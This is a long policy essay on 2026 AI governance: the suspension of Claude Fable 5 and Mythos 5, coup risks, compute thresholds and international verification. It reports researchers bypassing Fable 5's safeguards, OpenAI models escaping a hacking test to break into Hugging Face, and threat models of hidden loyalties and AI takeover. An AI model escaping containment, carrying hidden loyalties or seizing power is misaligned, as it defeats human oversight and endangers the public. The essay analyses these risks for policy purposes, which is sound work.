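On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted partners, for finding and repairing flaws. Three days later, neither version was available.

Anthropic received an export-control order from the US Commerce Department at 5:21 pm on Friday, June 12. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order barred every foreign national from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality as they logged in, so it switched the models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

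The government's reason was security. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Users who got past the safeguards might be able to use the hacking skills of Mythos, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous to release widely. The concern was reasonable in principle, since Anthropic accepted that somebody would probably find a general way around the safeguards eventually.

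Anthropic thought the finding was minor. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic was testing its own product, but others could check this specific claim. Researchers at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre later agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

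On June 26 the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reports that there were about 100, all operating or defending critical infrastructure. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, wrote that Anthropic had "agreed to proactively detect and address security risks". Bove (2026) called the result a fragile truce in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

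The order used legal authority for a stated security purpose, and Anthropic complied while disagreeing with it. The order still shows how much a customer of a guarded provider depends on decisions made elsewhere. A designer in Lisbon or a programmer in Ohio lost the model because of a dispute that involved neither of them. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the American law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the order as the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model. The firm warned that some companies could depend on Fable 5 without realising it, because their software might have switched to the newest model automatically. It advised them to find every connection and plan how to reroute it.

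The disruption was probably modest, because few customers could have come to rely on a model in three days, and customers could go back to Claude Opus 4.8. If Anthropic had been the only provider and the order had covered all its models, a hospital that used them to schedule operations would have had to return to scheduling by hand that evening.

Switching to a rival might not have solved the problem for long. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Competing providers in one country answer to the same government, so a customer who wants protection from its decisions needs a provider in another country or a private copy of a model.

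The government also gained closer access to Anthropic from the episode. The company promised to give officials early use of important models and their safeguards, share information about misuse, and set aside staff and computing power for joint research. Anthropic presents these promises as an extension of earlier cooperation, and many of them would make its models safer. But a company that has just seen the government suspend its best product has a strong incentive to agree, even if no official makes a threat. Clear rules about when officials may block a model would reduce that pressure. In its June 12 statement, Anthropic had accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but objected that the order did not follow a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

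### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic and the US government were already fighting over who could set limits on the use of Claude. The Pentagon wanted contracts that let it use AI models "for any lawful purpose". Anthropic wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026, after the company refused the Pentagon's terms, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its models. In early March the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which barred the armed forces from using Claude and defence contractors from using it on government contracts (Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

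Anthropic challenged the decision, and the courts have split. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) recounts that in August a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation two to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

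Both sides had reason to worry about depending on the other. An army that relies on a company's model has to consider whether the company could change or withdraw it during a war, and the company has to consider what the army will do with it. The government could have dealt with its worry by buying from another company. The designation went further, because Anthropic also lost customers among defence contractors, and other AI companies could see what might happen to them if they refused.

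Some observers saw the June order as further punishment of Anthropic. The timing makes that suspicion understandable, but the evidence for it is thin. The government lifted the order within three weeks, and it had made a similar request to OpenAI. Kahn also quotes a security researcher, Peter Girnus, who thought the company had brought the order on itself by describing its product as a munition.

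A provider's refusal restrains a government only if the government cannot easily get an equally good model elsewhere. If five companies sell similar models and four accept the Pentagon's terms, the fifth company's refusal changes little. An open-weight model removes the check entirely, since a surveillance agency can download it without anyone's permission. A sole provider could refuse much more effectively, but the government would have a far stronger reason to take it over, and nobody could restrain the provider if it made demands of its own.

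### Seizing power with few helpers

A ruler cannot coerce a country alone. Soldiers have to obey orders, officials have to keep records, and workers have to keep the electricity running. If enough of them refuse, the ruler's threats lose their force. *Extreme power concentration*, published by 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice on global problems, argues that AI could remove much of this check. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that a small group could use AI to seize power.

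The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and all of them had to be willing to do the work. If AI systems could do most of the work on such a project, the people in charge would need to persuade far fewer others. Access to the best systems would probably be unequal, because companies already use some models internally before they sell them. If AI also took over AI research, the leading developer's models might improve so quickly that its rivals fell far behind.

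80,000 Hours then describes how someone might turn that advantage into control of a state:

- **Loyalty to a leader:** A government could train military AI systems to obey the head of state instead of the law, and the head of state could then order a coup that human officers would have refused.
- **Hidden loyalty:** People inside a company could train a model to serve them secretly. If that model helped to build later ones, it might pass the loyalty on until such systems were working in the army.
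- **Hacking:** A company or country with much better hacking skills might disable or take over many military systems at once.

A coup might not need a large force, since a few battalions have sometimes taken power by persuading the rest of the army not to intervene. Control could also shift without a coup. If AI companies paid most of a country's taxes, its government would have less financial reason to care about citizens' health or education, and biased AI advisers could make the shift harder for people to notice.

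Keeping power would become easier too. Strikes would do little harm if nobody needed the strikers' labour, and soldiers could not refuse to fire on a crowd if machines did the firing. AI systems might also go on enforcing a dictator's wishes after the dictator's death. 80,000 Hours therefore expects such a regime to be very hard to reverse, and thinks that people willing to seize power by force are unlikely to be kind once they have it.

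### How strong is the argument?

Nothing like this has happened, so the case rests on a chain of predictions. 80,000 Hours calls some of the routes speculative and part of its own reasoning about the harms brittle, and it takes several objections seriously.

AI may not become powerful enough for this argument to hold. The most doubtful assumption is that one company's lead would last. Open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed ones by about three to ten months, which is not enough for one company to overpower a state with today's systems. If automated research sped up progress, however, a six-month lead might become a much larger difference in ability. The measured lags also leave out models that companies keep to themselves, so they are weak evidence of the gap that matters most here, between a company's best internal model and the models available to everyone else.

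Existing institutions would also fight back. Coups almost never succeed in mature democracies, and nearly everyone, including most powerful people, would lose if a small group took control. Armies have good reasons to test weapons before trusting them. These protections are strong as long as people can see the danger and still have the means to resist. They would weaken if a war pushed armies to deploy AI in a hurry, or if AI had already replaced the staff who might have reported a plot.

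Plotters might also fear their own AI, because using it to take over a country is a terrible risk if they cannot be sure it pursues their goals. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that this makes the danger worse. People who attempt such a coup have to trust AI with the job and cannot easily have humans control it at the same time, which makes it much easier for a misaligned system to take power for itself. Cautious plotters would hold back, but reckless ones might go ahead and let the AI take control of the country.

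In choosing between few and many holders, the most important objection is that concentration has benefits. 80,000 Hours accepts that the risk of catastrophic misuse, such as an attack with an engineered disease, would be much lower if only one actor had dangerous capabilities. A sole developer would also face less pressure to neglect safety. But the race to become the sole developer could make everyone more reckless, and regulation or international agreements might reduce misuse without a monopoly. 80,000 Hours is unsure whether concentration would make other AI risks better or worse overall.

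### Frequent harms and rare ones

Extortion happens thousands of times a year, and each case usually harms one person or organisation. The victims can often recover, police can learn from one case how to prevent the next, and a policy that fails can be changed. A seizure of power might never happen, but if it did, it would affect everyone in the country and could remove the courts and newspapers that normally correct mistakes.

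A break-even calculation lets us compare the risks without putting an exact price on such an event. Suppose moving from one provider to several would raise losses from extortion by $1 billion a year and lower the yearly chance of a seizure of power from 0.2% to 0.1%. The move is worthwhile if a seizure of power is worse than losing $1 trillion, since 0.1% of $1 trillion is $1 billion. Most people would probably think losing their democracy for decades is worse than that. Over 50 years, the move would cut the total risk of a seizure from about 10% to about 5%.

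The result depends on two invented probabilities that nobody can measure. Someone who thinks the real reduction is a thousandth as large would need the seizure to be worse than losing $1,000 trillion. Money is also a poor measure of harm on either side. When a teenager dies by suicide after being blackmailed with a fake picture, the harm is far greater than the $500 the blackmailer demanded.

Spreading AI widely also risks rare disasters, such as an engineered pandemic, that could cost far more than a trillion dollars. So the comparison works for extortion and hacking for money, but it cannot justify spreading every capability. A policy could allow many providers of general AI and still restrict access to expert-level virology skills.

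### Do several competing providers help?

A middle option is for several providers to have similar models and for each to guard its own. This is meant to let them restrain one another without making extortion much easier.

More providers give an extortionist more chances to find one that complies. Suppose each provider stops 90% of extortionists' requests. With one provider, 10% of requests succeed, but with five that make their mistakes independently, a criminal who tries them all succeeds with 41%. Open-weight models make this increase less important. If a downloaded model could do the job in 60% of cases, the share of requests that succeed somewhere rises from 64% with one provider to 76% with five. Providers can narrow the gap further by warning each other about criminals they have banned.

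Adding providers has a less certain effect on seizures of power, because each new provider might also attempt one. In the table, each independent holder of the most powerful AI has an assumed 1% chance per year of attempting a takeover. Both this figure and the chances of success are guesses.

| Who holds the most powerful AI | Chance of an attempt each year | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Chance of a takeover each year |
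|---|---|---|---|
| One company with no rival | 1% | 20% | 0.20% |
| Five near-equals that can block each other | 5% | 1% | 0.05% |
| Five that can barely block each other | 5% | 5% | 0.25% |
| Five that all follow one government's orders | 1% | 20% | 0.20% |

Five holders are safer than one only if their rivalry cuts each one's chance of success to less than a fifth of what a single holder's would be. That is plausible if their models are about equally good and each can detect and expose what the others do, but much less so if one is far ahead or if they work so secretly that nobody notices a plot.

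The problem in the last row is the hardest to fix through competition. Anthropic and OpenAI compete fiercely, yet within the same few weeks the US government restricted one and asked the other to hold back. The government was trying to prevent misuse, but one with worse motives could use the same authority over every company in its territory. 80,000 Hours points out that tighter government control of AI companies makes a takeover by a company less likely but a takeover by officials more likely.

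Protection from a government has to come from courts, legislatures and providers in other countries. 80,000 Hours suggests building data centres in democracies outside the United States, writing contracts so that neither the state nor a laboratory gets too much influence, and protecting employees who report wrongdoing. It would share the best capabilities widely when that is safe, and otherwise give access to several trusted bodies, such as Congress and independent auditors, so that no single office has abilities that everyone else lacks. Extortionists would gain little from this restricted access, because none of those bodies sells to the public. But any of them could leak the model or have it stolen, so each would need security as good as the provider's.

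## Checking compliance when providers are few or many

A law against AI misuse does little unless a regulator can tell whether companies follow it. Within one country, the regulator may need to check that a developer tested a model before release, that the promised safeguards are running, that providers turn away barred customers, and that companies report serious incidents. The difficulty of each check depends mostly on where the model runs.

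| Check | Closed model | Open-weight model | Narrow system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Needs the provider's cooperation | Anyone can repeat the tests on a downloaded copy | Possible only if the regulator knows the system exists |
| Safeguards | Inspectors can examine the live service | Inspectors can examine hosts but not private copies | Often none to examine |
| Barred users | Account records show who had access | Only hosts have accounts | A seller may have records |
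| Incidents | Inspectors can compare reports with the provider's logs | Mostly known from hosts and victims | Mostly known from victims |

Testing is the one check that open weights make easier. The other checks concern what happens each time somebody uses the model, and a regulator cannot inspect computers it does not know about.

### Auditing a few large firms

If five companies provide all the capable models, a regulator can afford to put inspectors in each of them. It can also require each company to hold a licence, and withdraw that licence if the company fails an audit.

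Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out a plan for a voluntary version of such audits. Evaluators from several independent organisations would verify safety practices and report incidents, with access comparable to that of the company's own risk assessment staff. This is much more access than outsiders normally get, but Anthropic could end the arrangement because it is voluntary. A law could make it permanent and let the regulator choose the evaluators.

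Inspectors would still rely heavily on records that the company creates. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company log all its computing work, with the chips, user and model involved, and publish how much of it goes to making AI more capable. They concede that the basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would be under great pressure to cheat, for example by labeling a training run as work for customers. They think further auditing measures could reduce the error to about 6%. For a company with 500,000 chips, that is 30,000 chips. If those were Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip from 2022, running at 40% of their peak speed, they could perform 10^26 operations in a little over three months. Anthropic has since disclosed that this is enough to train a leading model.

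Incident reports are also limited because a company can report only what it has noticed. When OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI did not identify the problem for around ten days, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026). By then, Hugging Face had already contained the attack and told law enforcement. A regulator that also collected reports from victims would have heard about it sooner than one that waited for the developer.

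Finding a violation is of little use if the penalty is too small. Suppose a provider spends $4 billion a year answering users, and classifiers account for 5% of that. Switching them off would save $200 million. If audits catch half of the companies that do this, the fine must exceed $400 million to make cheating unprofitable on average. A large company could pay such a fine, but a regulator might hesitate to suspend the licence of a provider that hospitals and banks depend on. Smaller penalties, such as blocking the company's next release while its existing service continues, are easier to carry out.

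With one dominant provider, the threat of suspension is even less credible, and the regulator has no rival firm's engineers or test results to learn good practice from. If the state controls the provider, the inspectors and the people they inspect answer to the same government, so courts, legislators and journalists need legal rights to see the records.

### Who is responsible for an open-weight model?

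A law can place duties on the developer before release, on the cloud companies that rent out computers, or on the people who use the model.

The developer is the easiest to find. After the US executive order on AI of October 2023, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, observed that a handful of well-resourced companies had made many of the popular open models, so overseeing them was relatively feasible. Such developers are still few, but several of the most important are now Chinese, and American or European regulators cannot easily inspect them. Developers cannot control later modifications, so the EU's voluntary code of practice for general AI models emphasises safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to businesses that adopt a model, according to *Beyond the Binary*.

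A developer might also have to pay for harm afterwards. Mishcon de Reya, a British law firm, asks whether releasing an open-weight model that later enables a large attack would count as negligence, and finds no precedent. Even under a clear rule, liability would be hard to prove because investigators often cannot tell which model an attacker used.

Cloud companies know who is paying for a machine and how much computing that customer uses. They may know much less about what the customer is doing, and many customers have good reasons to keep their data private. Cloud companies also have no contact with people who own a suitable computer and so don't need to rent one.

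Rules for users work best on organisations that have a reputation and assets to lose. A regulator can require a bank to record which models it runs and to keep their safeguards on, but criminals will ignore the same rule. Meta's licence for its open-weight models prohibited military use, but *Beyond the Binary* notes allegations that the models were used for Chinese military purposes anyway. According to CSET, oversight of open models depends on users being transparent, which malicious users will not be.

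### Policing acts instead of systems

Narrow systems are too numerous to inspect one by one. In July 2025, Hugging Face alone hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models. If each took one inspector a week, checking them all would take about 4,000 working years. Many people would also keep their modified versions private.

To catch misuse of most narrow AI systems, police and regulators have to look for the harmful act, such as a false invoice or a threatening message. They can target a product when it has an identifiable seller and an obvious harmful purpose, as the EU has done with nudification apps. But a voice-cloning program may have both film studios and fraudsters as customers, and its seller may not know which are which.

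Waiting for misuse to happen before acting works badly if the first case could cause a pandemic. *Beyond the Binary* compares two American reports on biological misuse. The National Academies of Sciences report focused on specialised tools, such as protein design software, and found that they could not by themselves create pathogens capable of causing a pandemic. The RAND Corporation report mainly examined general language models and warned that they were quickly approaching expert performance in biology. Both found that making a biological weapon still required substantial expertise. A regulator that watched only general models or only specialised tools could miss someone who used a general model to learn how to operate a specialised tool.

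### Compute thresholds

Regulators cannot examine every model closely, so they need a quick way to choose which ones to examine. A compute threshold applies extra duties to any model whose training took more than a set number of operations. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25, and the US government's AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025 used 10^26. A developer can estimate how many operations a model will need before training begins, but cannot do the same for most test results. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using compute thresholds as a first filter, followed by evaluations and risk assessments that help decide which safeguards a model needs.

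On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that set new performance records. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that he attributes this to rapid algorithmic progress. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said outsiders had generally overestimated the company's training compute, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish also said that the Hugging Face incident had fallen outside regulation because of reliance on a 10^26 threshold.

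The disclosure covers most, but not all, of the year's models. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum discussion of the news, points out that the strongest ones, Mythos and Fable, could have used more compute. But a threshold that misses several frontier models is already a poor filter, and it gets worse as training becomes more efficient. If the compute needed for a given ability falls to a quarter each year, a model that took 10^26 operations takes about 6 × 10^24 two years later, below even the EU's threshold.

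It has also become harder to define what counts as a model's training compute. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* explains that when the EU drafted its law, the first phase of training, in which a model learns to predict text, used 90–99% of the compute. Developers now also rely on distillation, on training data written by other models, and on long later phases that teach a model to reason. A small model may have learned from the answers of a much larger one, but its total doesn't include the compute used to train the larger model.

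The total computation used to train a model is harder to verify when training is spread across several sites. Suppose a developer splits a run of 8 × 10^25 operations evenly among four data centres owned by different companies. Each owner sees only 2 × 10^25 and might conclude that the run is far below a legal threshold of 5 × 10^25. The law still applies if it counts operations per model, but the regulator has to combine all four owners' records or trust the developer's total.

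Lowering the threshold would cover more of the dangerous models, and Anthropic has recommended 10^25 since June 2026. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most developers because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently. That is some evidence against a purely commercial motive. David Sacks objects that Anthropic's draft bill, which uses this threshold, would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, including startups (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)). Anthropic favours an exemption for small developers, which would answer part of that objection but would also exempt a small developer with a dangerous model.

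The number of models above any fixed compute threshold grows as computing gets cheaper. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that compute thresholds will capture between 103 and 306 models by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concludes that regulators will have to cope with a large number of models or keep raising the threshold. But raising it would exempt more of the efficient models that Kaplan described. A single fixed threshold therefore cannot keep the regulator's workload small and still catch every dangerous model.

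### Testing what a model can do

A regulator could instead set rules based on what a model can do. For example, it might require strict safeguards for any model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen, however little compute its training took.

Another possible measure is pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first phase of training. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that companies adopt common limits based partly on loss and cross each one only once they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the sharing of such data but warned that loss does not measure what a model learns in later training. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI's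 GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 but scored only 137, compared with 149 for o3. A limit on loss alone would also encourage companies to do more later training. Anthropic proposes using three measures together: what a finished model can do, whether it can escape monitoring, and how much AI contributes to building new systems.

Tests of finished models are closer to what matters, but they show only what the testers managed to get the model to do. Someone else may get more out of it with better instructions or further training. This limitation is most serious for open-weight models, because a fair test has to include what a malicious user could turn the model into. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, recounts how OpenAI deliberately trained copies of gpt-oss to perform harmful tasks before releasing it in August 2025. OpenAI went ahead with the release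 because the model did not seem substantially more dangerous than existing ones. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released similar models without comparable published tests.

OpenAI's test was sensible for a single release but is a poor standard for an industry. If ten developers each publish a model only 10% more dangerous than the last, the tenth is about 2.6 times as dangerous as the model they started from, even though every release passed the test. A fixed standard, such as a limit on how much a model helps a novice, avoids this drift.

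Companies may also set very different standards. *Beyond the Binary* notes that Anthropic applied special precautions to Claude Opus 4 because it might help with weapons, but did not publish the exact tests and thresholds. Meanwhile, DeepSeek published the weights of R1, which did better than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. R1 may still have been less dangerous than Opus 4, since general benchmarks do not measure help with weapons, but nobody outside the companies could tell without a shared test.

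Testing can itself cause harm. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills, for which OpenAI had made them less likely to refuse. A regulator that requires such tests therefore has to set rules for containing them.

### Releasing models in tiers

*Beyond the Binary*, by researchers at the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, proposes levels of access between publishing a model's weights and withholding them, with each model's level based on its test results. Most models could still be open to everyone. If a model exceeds a safety threshold but would be valuable to science, the developer could allow downloads only by researchers whose identity and credentials it had checked. Medical databases such as UK Biobank already control access in a similar way. Developers could also let researchers experiment with a model in a sandbox, a closed environment that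 doesn't give them the weights.

Government AI safety institutes would develop the thresholds with specialists in fields such as chemical weapons. Developers might have to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a model meets the standard. Security agencies could share classified knowledge with the institutes, which could turn it into guidance without publishing the details.

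The tier for checked researchers is the weakest part of this plan. If 200 groups each have a 0.5% chance per year of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak in a year is about 63%. Sandboxes give much better protection because the weights never leave the developer. Sandboxes would satisfy many researchers who only need to run experiments, but they would not help a hospital that cannot send patients' records elsewhere. Both kinds of access also cost money to run.

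A tiered system must be legally binding to prevent developers from choosing their own tier. Mishcon de Reya thinks capability thresholds are the right structure for regulation but does not want AI companies to set them alone.

### What the law required by late 2026

The EU has gone furthest. Its AI Act requires developers of the largest general models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A code of practice, finished in July 2025, explains how to comply. Developers carry out or arrange the evaluations themselves, and no official has to approve a model before release.

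In the United States, President Biden's 2023 order set reporting requirements for developers of advanced models, but President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. Six months later, *Beyond the Binary* found only voluntary federal guidelines. The order that took Fable 5 offline in June 2026 used export controls, which let officials block a model but do not give developers a test to prepare for. Anthropic was still calling for mandatory testing that July, and its draft bill was circulating in Congress in October.

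Britain's AISI is one of the most experienced government testing bodies, but companies have no general legal duty to submit models to it. In mid-2025, observers expected the government to introduce an AI bill that year, but Britain still had no such law in late 2026.

### Checking who rents the chips

Cloud companies can check customers much as banks do, by confirming their identity, finding out who owns a business, and asking questions when its activity does not match its stated purpose. Company ownership is often easier to establish than facts about individual users. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality. These checks still depend on accurate documents, and someone using a stolen account passes as the real customer.

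Since November 19, 2026, American export rules have made some of these facts legally important. Chinese companies had been able to use advanced American chips without importing them, by renting time in data centres in other countries. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the new rule to stop this way of getting round its limits on shipping chips (BIS (2026)).

According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers covered chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" computing power to certain companies. These are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. They include Singapore subsidiaries of Chinese companies.

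Computing power is significant if it exceeds 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed used in export law. An H100 is rated at about 16,000, so the limit is roughly 750 H100s. Data centres that share work through a network count together. The rule also applies if a data centre takes on Chinese customers after buying the chips. Data centres that already served such customers above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

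A chip seller has to learn about both its buyer and the buyer's customers. It needs to know who ultimately owns those customers, how much computing power they will get and whether the buyer's sites are linked. American export law treats deliberate avoidance of the facts as knowledge, so a seller cannot safely refuse to ask. But a seller who asks reasonable questions and gets convincing false answers may not know enough for the rule to apply.

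A customer could try to evade the rule by hiding its parent company behind other owners or renting through an intermediary. The rule covers computing provided "for" a Chinese company as well as to it, which should include intermediaries, but somebody still has to discover the connection. A customer could also divide its work among unrelated data centres. At 40% of peak speed, 750 H100s would need a little over a year to perform 10^25 operations. Four data centres, each just below the limit, could do it in about three months if the customer could make them work together efficiently. A regulator would have to compare the four companies' records to see the pattern.

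The same rule formally withdraws most of the AI Diffusion Framework, including its export classification for model weights. This leaves mainly chips under control, which suits a policy aimed at large Chinese developers but does little about ordinary misuse. The Braunschweig researchers wrote their phishing emails on one graphics card, and a fraudster in any country who rents the same card for 50 hours is far below any limit in the rule.

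## Verifiable infrastructure for international agreements

Most national rules on AI apply only within the country that makes them. If providers in one country refuse a criminal's requests, the criminal can try a provider in another. If one government makes its companies develop AI more slowly, foreign rivals may overtake them, and a rival's promise to slow down too gives little assurance if nobody can check it. Some people therefore think that neither guarding dangerous capabilities within one country nor spreading them widely is enough. They want countries to agree on limits and to verify, without relying on trust, that each party keeps to them.

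### Lax suppliers and fast rivals

Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors* collects essays by American and Chinese members of a dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have held since 2019. One essayist, Kyle Chan, calls it "safety arbitrage" when malicious users look for the least restrictive AI system in either country. Chan suggests common rules on what models may tell users about cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, so that attackers gain nothing by switching to the other country's systems.

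In a hypothetical example, providers in one country block 90% of harmful requests, while providers in another offer equally good services but block 30%. Attackers who know this all use the second country's services, so only 30% of their requests fail. That share would double if the second country's providers blocked 60%, but would stay the same if the first country's blocked 99%.

Developers face a similar problem when they consider slowing down. In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement eventually signed by 1,386 people, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They warned that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then advance faster than people can understand or control it. They said every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US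 government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes the statement as preparation for a slowdown that may become necessary, not a demand for one now.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Leading companies could gain from rules that stop others from catching up, but commercial interest explains less here than in the dispute over open weights, because the signatories work for direct competitors and asked only for tools.

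In September Amodei went further and called for a slower pace. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he proposed putting outside evaluators inside each company, setting common limits among companies in democracies, and coordinating with authoritarian governments as far as possible. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

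A country may benefit from slowing AI development alone. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that an American slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distill and less advanced methods to steal. China would take longer to catch up, but a Chinese company could still take the lead eventually.

### Agreements against misuse and limits on development

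Governments could agree to keep dangerous tools away from criminals and terrorists, or to limit what they build themselves. The first kind of agreement would restrict governments less. Zheng Lefeng, another of the Brookings essayists, writes that it would aim to stop third parties from misusing AI without holding back either country's development. Chan proposes that the two governments also share information about people who have tried to misuse models, and set up a hotline. If a criminal group attacked an American bank and made the attack look Chinese, officials could use the hotline to establish the source before either side retaliated. Qi Haotian recommends starting small, for instance with parallel safeguards on chemical and biological information, and avoiding restrictions that would leave poorer countries behind.

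The essayists also have doubts. Michael O'Hanlon points out that computers and biological laboratories lack the large, distinctive sites that make traditional arms control easier, and that countries have struggled to find a way to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. He expects cooperation against criminals to work only if the major powers share a purpose instead of using advanced technologies against each other. Zheng thinks an agreement between two countries would not be enough, because AI is cheap and easy to copy, and attackers would move to wherever the rules were weakest. The first official US–China talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, had no substantive outcome. Later that year the two presidents agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, a commitment Zheng calls largely symbolic.

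Shared safeguards would be fairly easy to check on hosted models, since officials in each country could send test requests to the other's public services. Safeguards on open-weight models are harder to check, because users can train away a model's refusals after officials have tested it. To reduce misuse of these models, the two governments would have to agree on which models companies may publish, and that comes much closer to limiting each other's AI.

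In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) propose a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. Their main fear is that AI much smarter than humans would escape control and cause human extinction. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, or the equivalent in other chips, outside a monitored site. The coalition would also restrict research into better algorithms. People could keep using existing AI, but the halt to more capable systems might last for decades.

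The ban would cover many models well behind the frontier. Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 operations and gpt-oss-120b at about 5 × 10^24. But it would do little about phishing or fabricated sexual images, because criminals already have models that are good enough for both. It would help against misuse by preventing any model from gaining new dangerous skills, such as giving expert help with engineered diseases.

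MIRI's researchers estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, which fits the measured capability lags. A pause by both countries without global enforcement might gain a couple of years. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that there is no political will for their agreement, and that it would sacrifice useful AI, give up the American lead and risk exposing secrets.

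Britain's proposed Manchester Compact includes elements of both kinds of agreement. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20 group of large economies to adopt it during Britain's presidency in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four "guardrails": people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks; and AI should serve purposes such as science and medicine while being kept out of the hands of bad actors.

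The proposal mentions independent experts but does not otherwise explain how one country would check another. AISI is due to publish draft standards for discussion. Britain is putting this agreement ahead of a domestic AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). But Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) points out that Britain needs the support of the United States and China. In August 2026 IFP, an American think tank, recommended that Washington use its AI talks with Beijing to prepare verification measures.

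### How one country could check another

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes verification as an exchange between a prover, who wants to demonstrate compliance, and a verifier, who checks it. The verifier could be a rival government or an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. For example, China and the United States might agree that no company may train a model with more than 10^25 operations unless the model passes a test for help with biological weapons. An American company with 10,000 chips would then be the prover, and an international inspectorate would be the verifier.

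The company first declares where its chips are and what it used them for, including the models, data and code involved. Dean and Larsen suggest that companies publish a summary of their computing every two weeks, with descriptions of a random sample of the projects that the companies say do not make AI more capable. Anthropic has already published a snapshot of how it divides its computing power. But self-reporting does not replace external oversight, as the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out.

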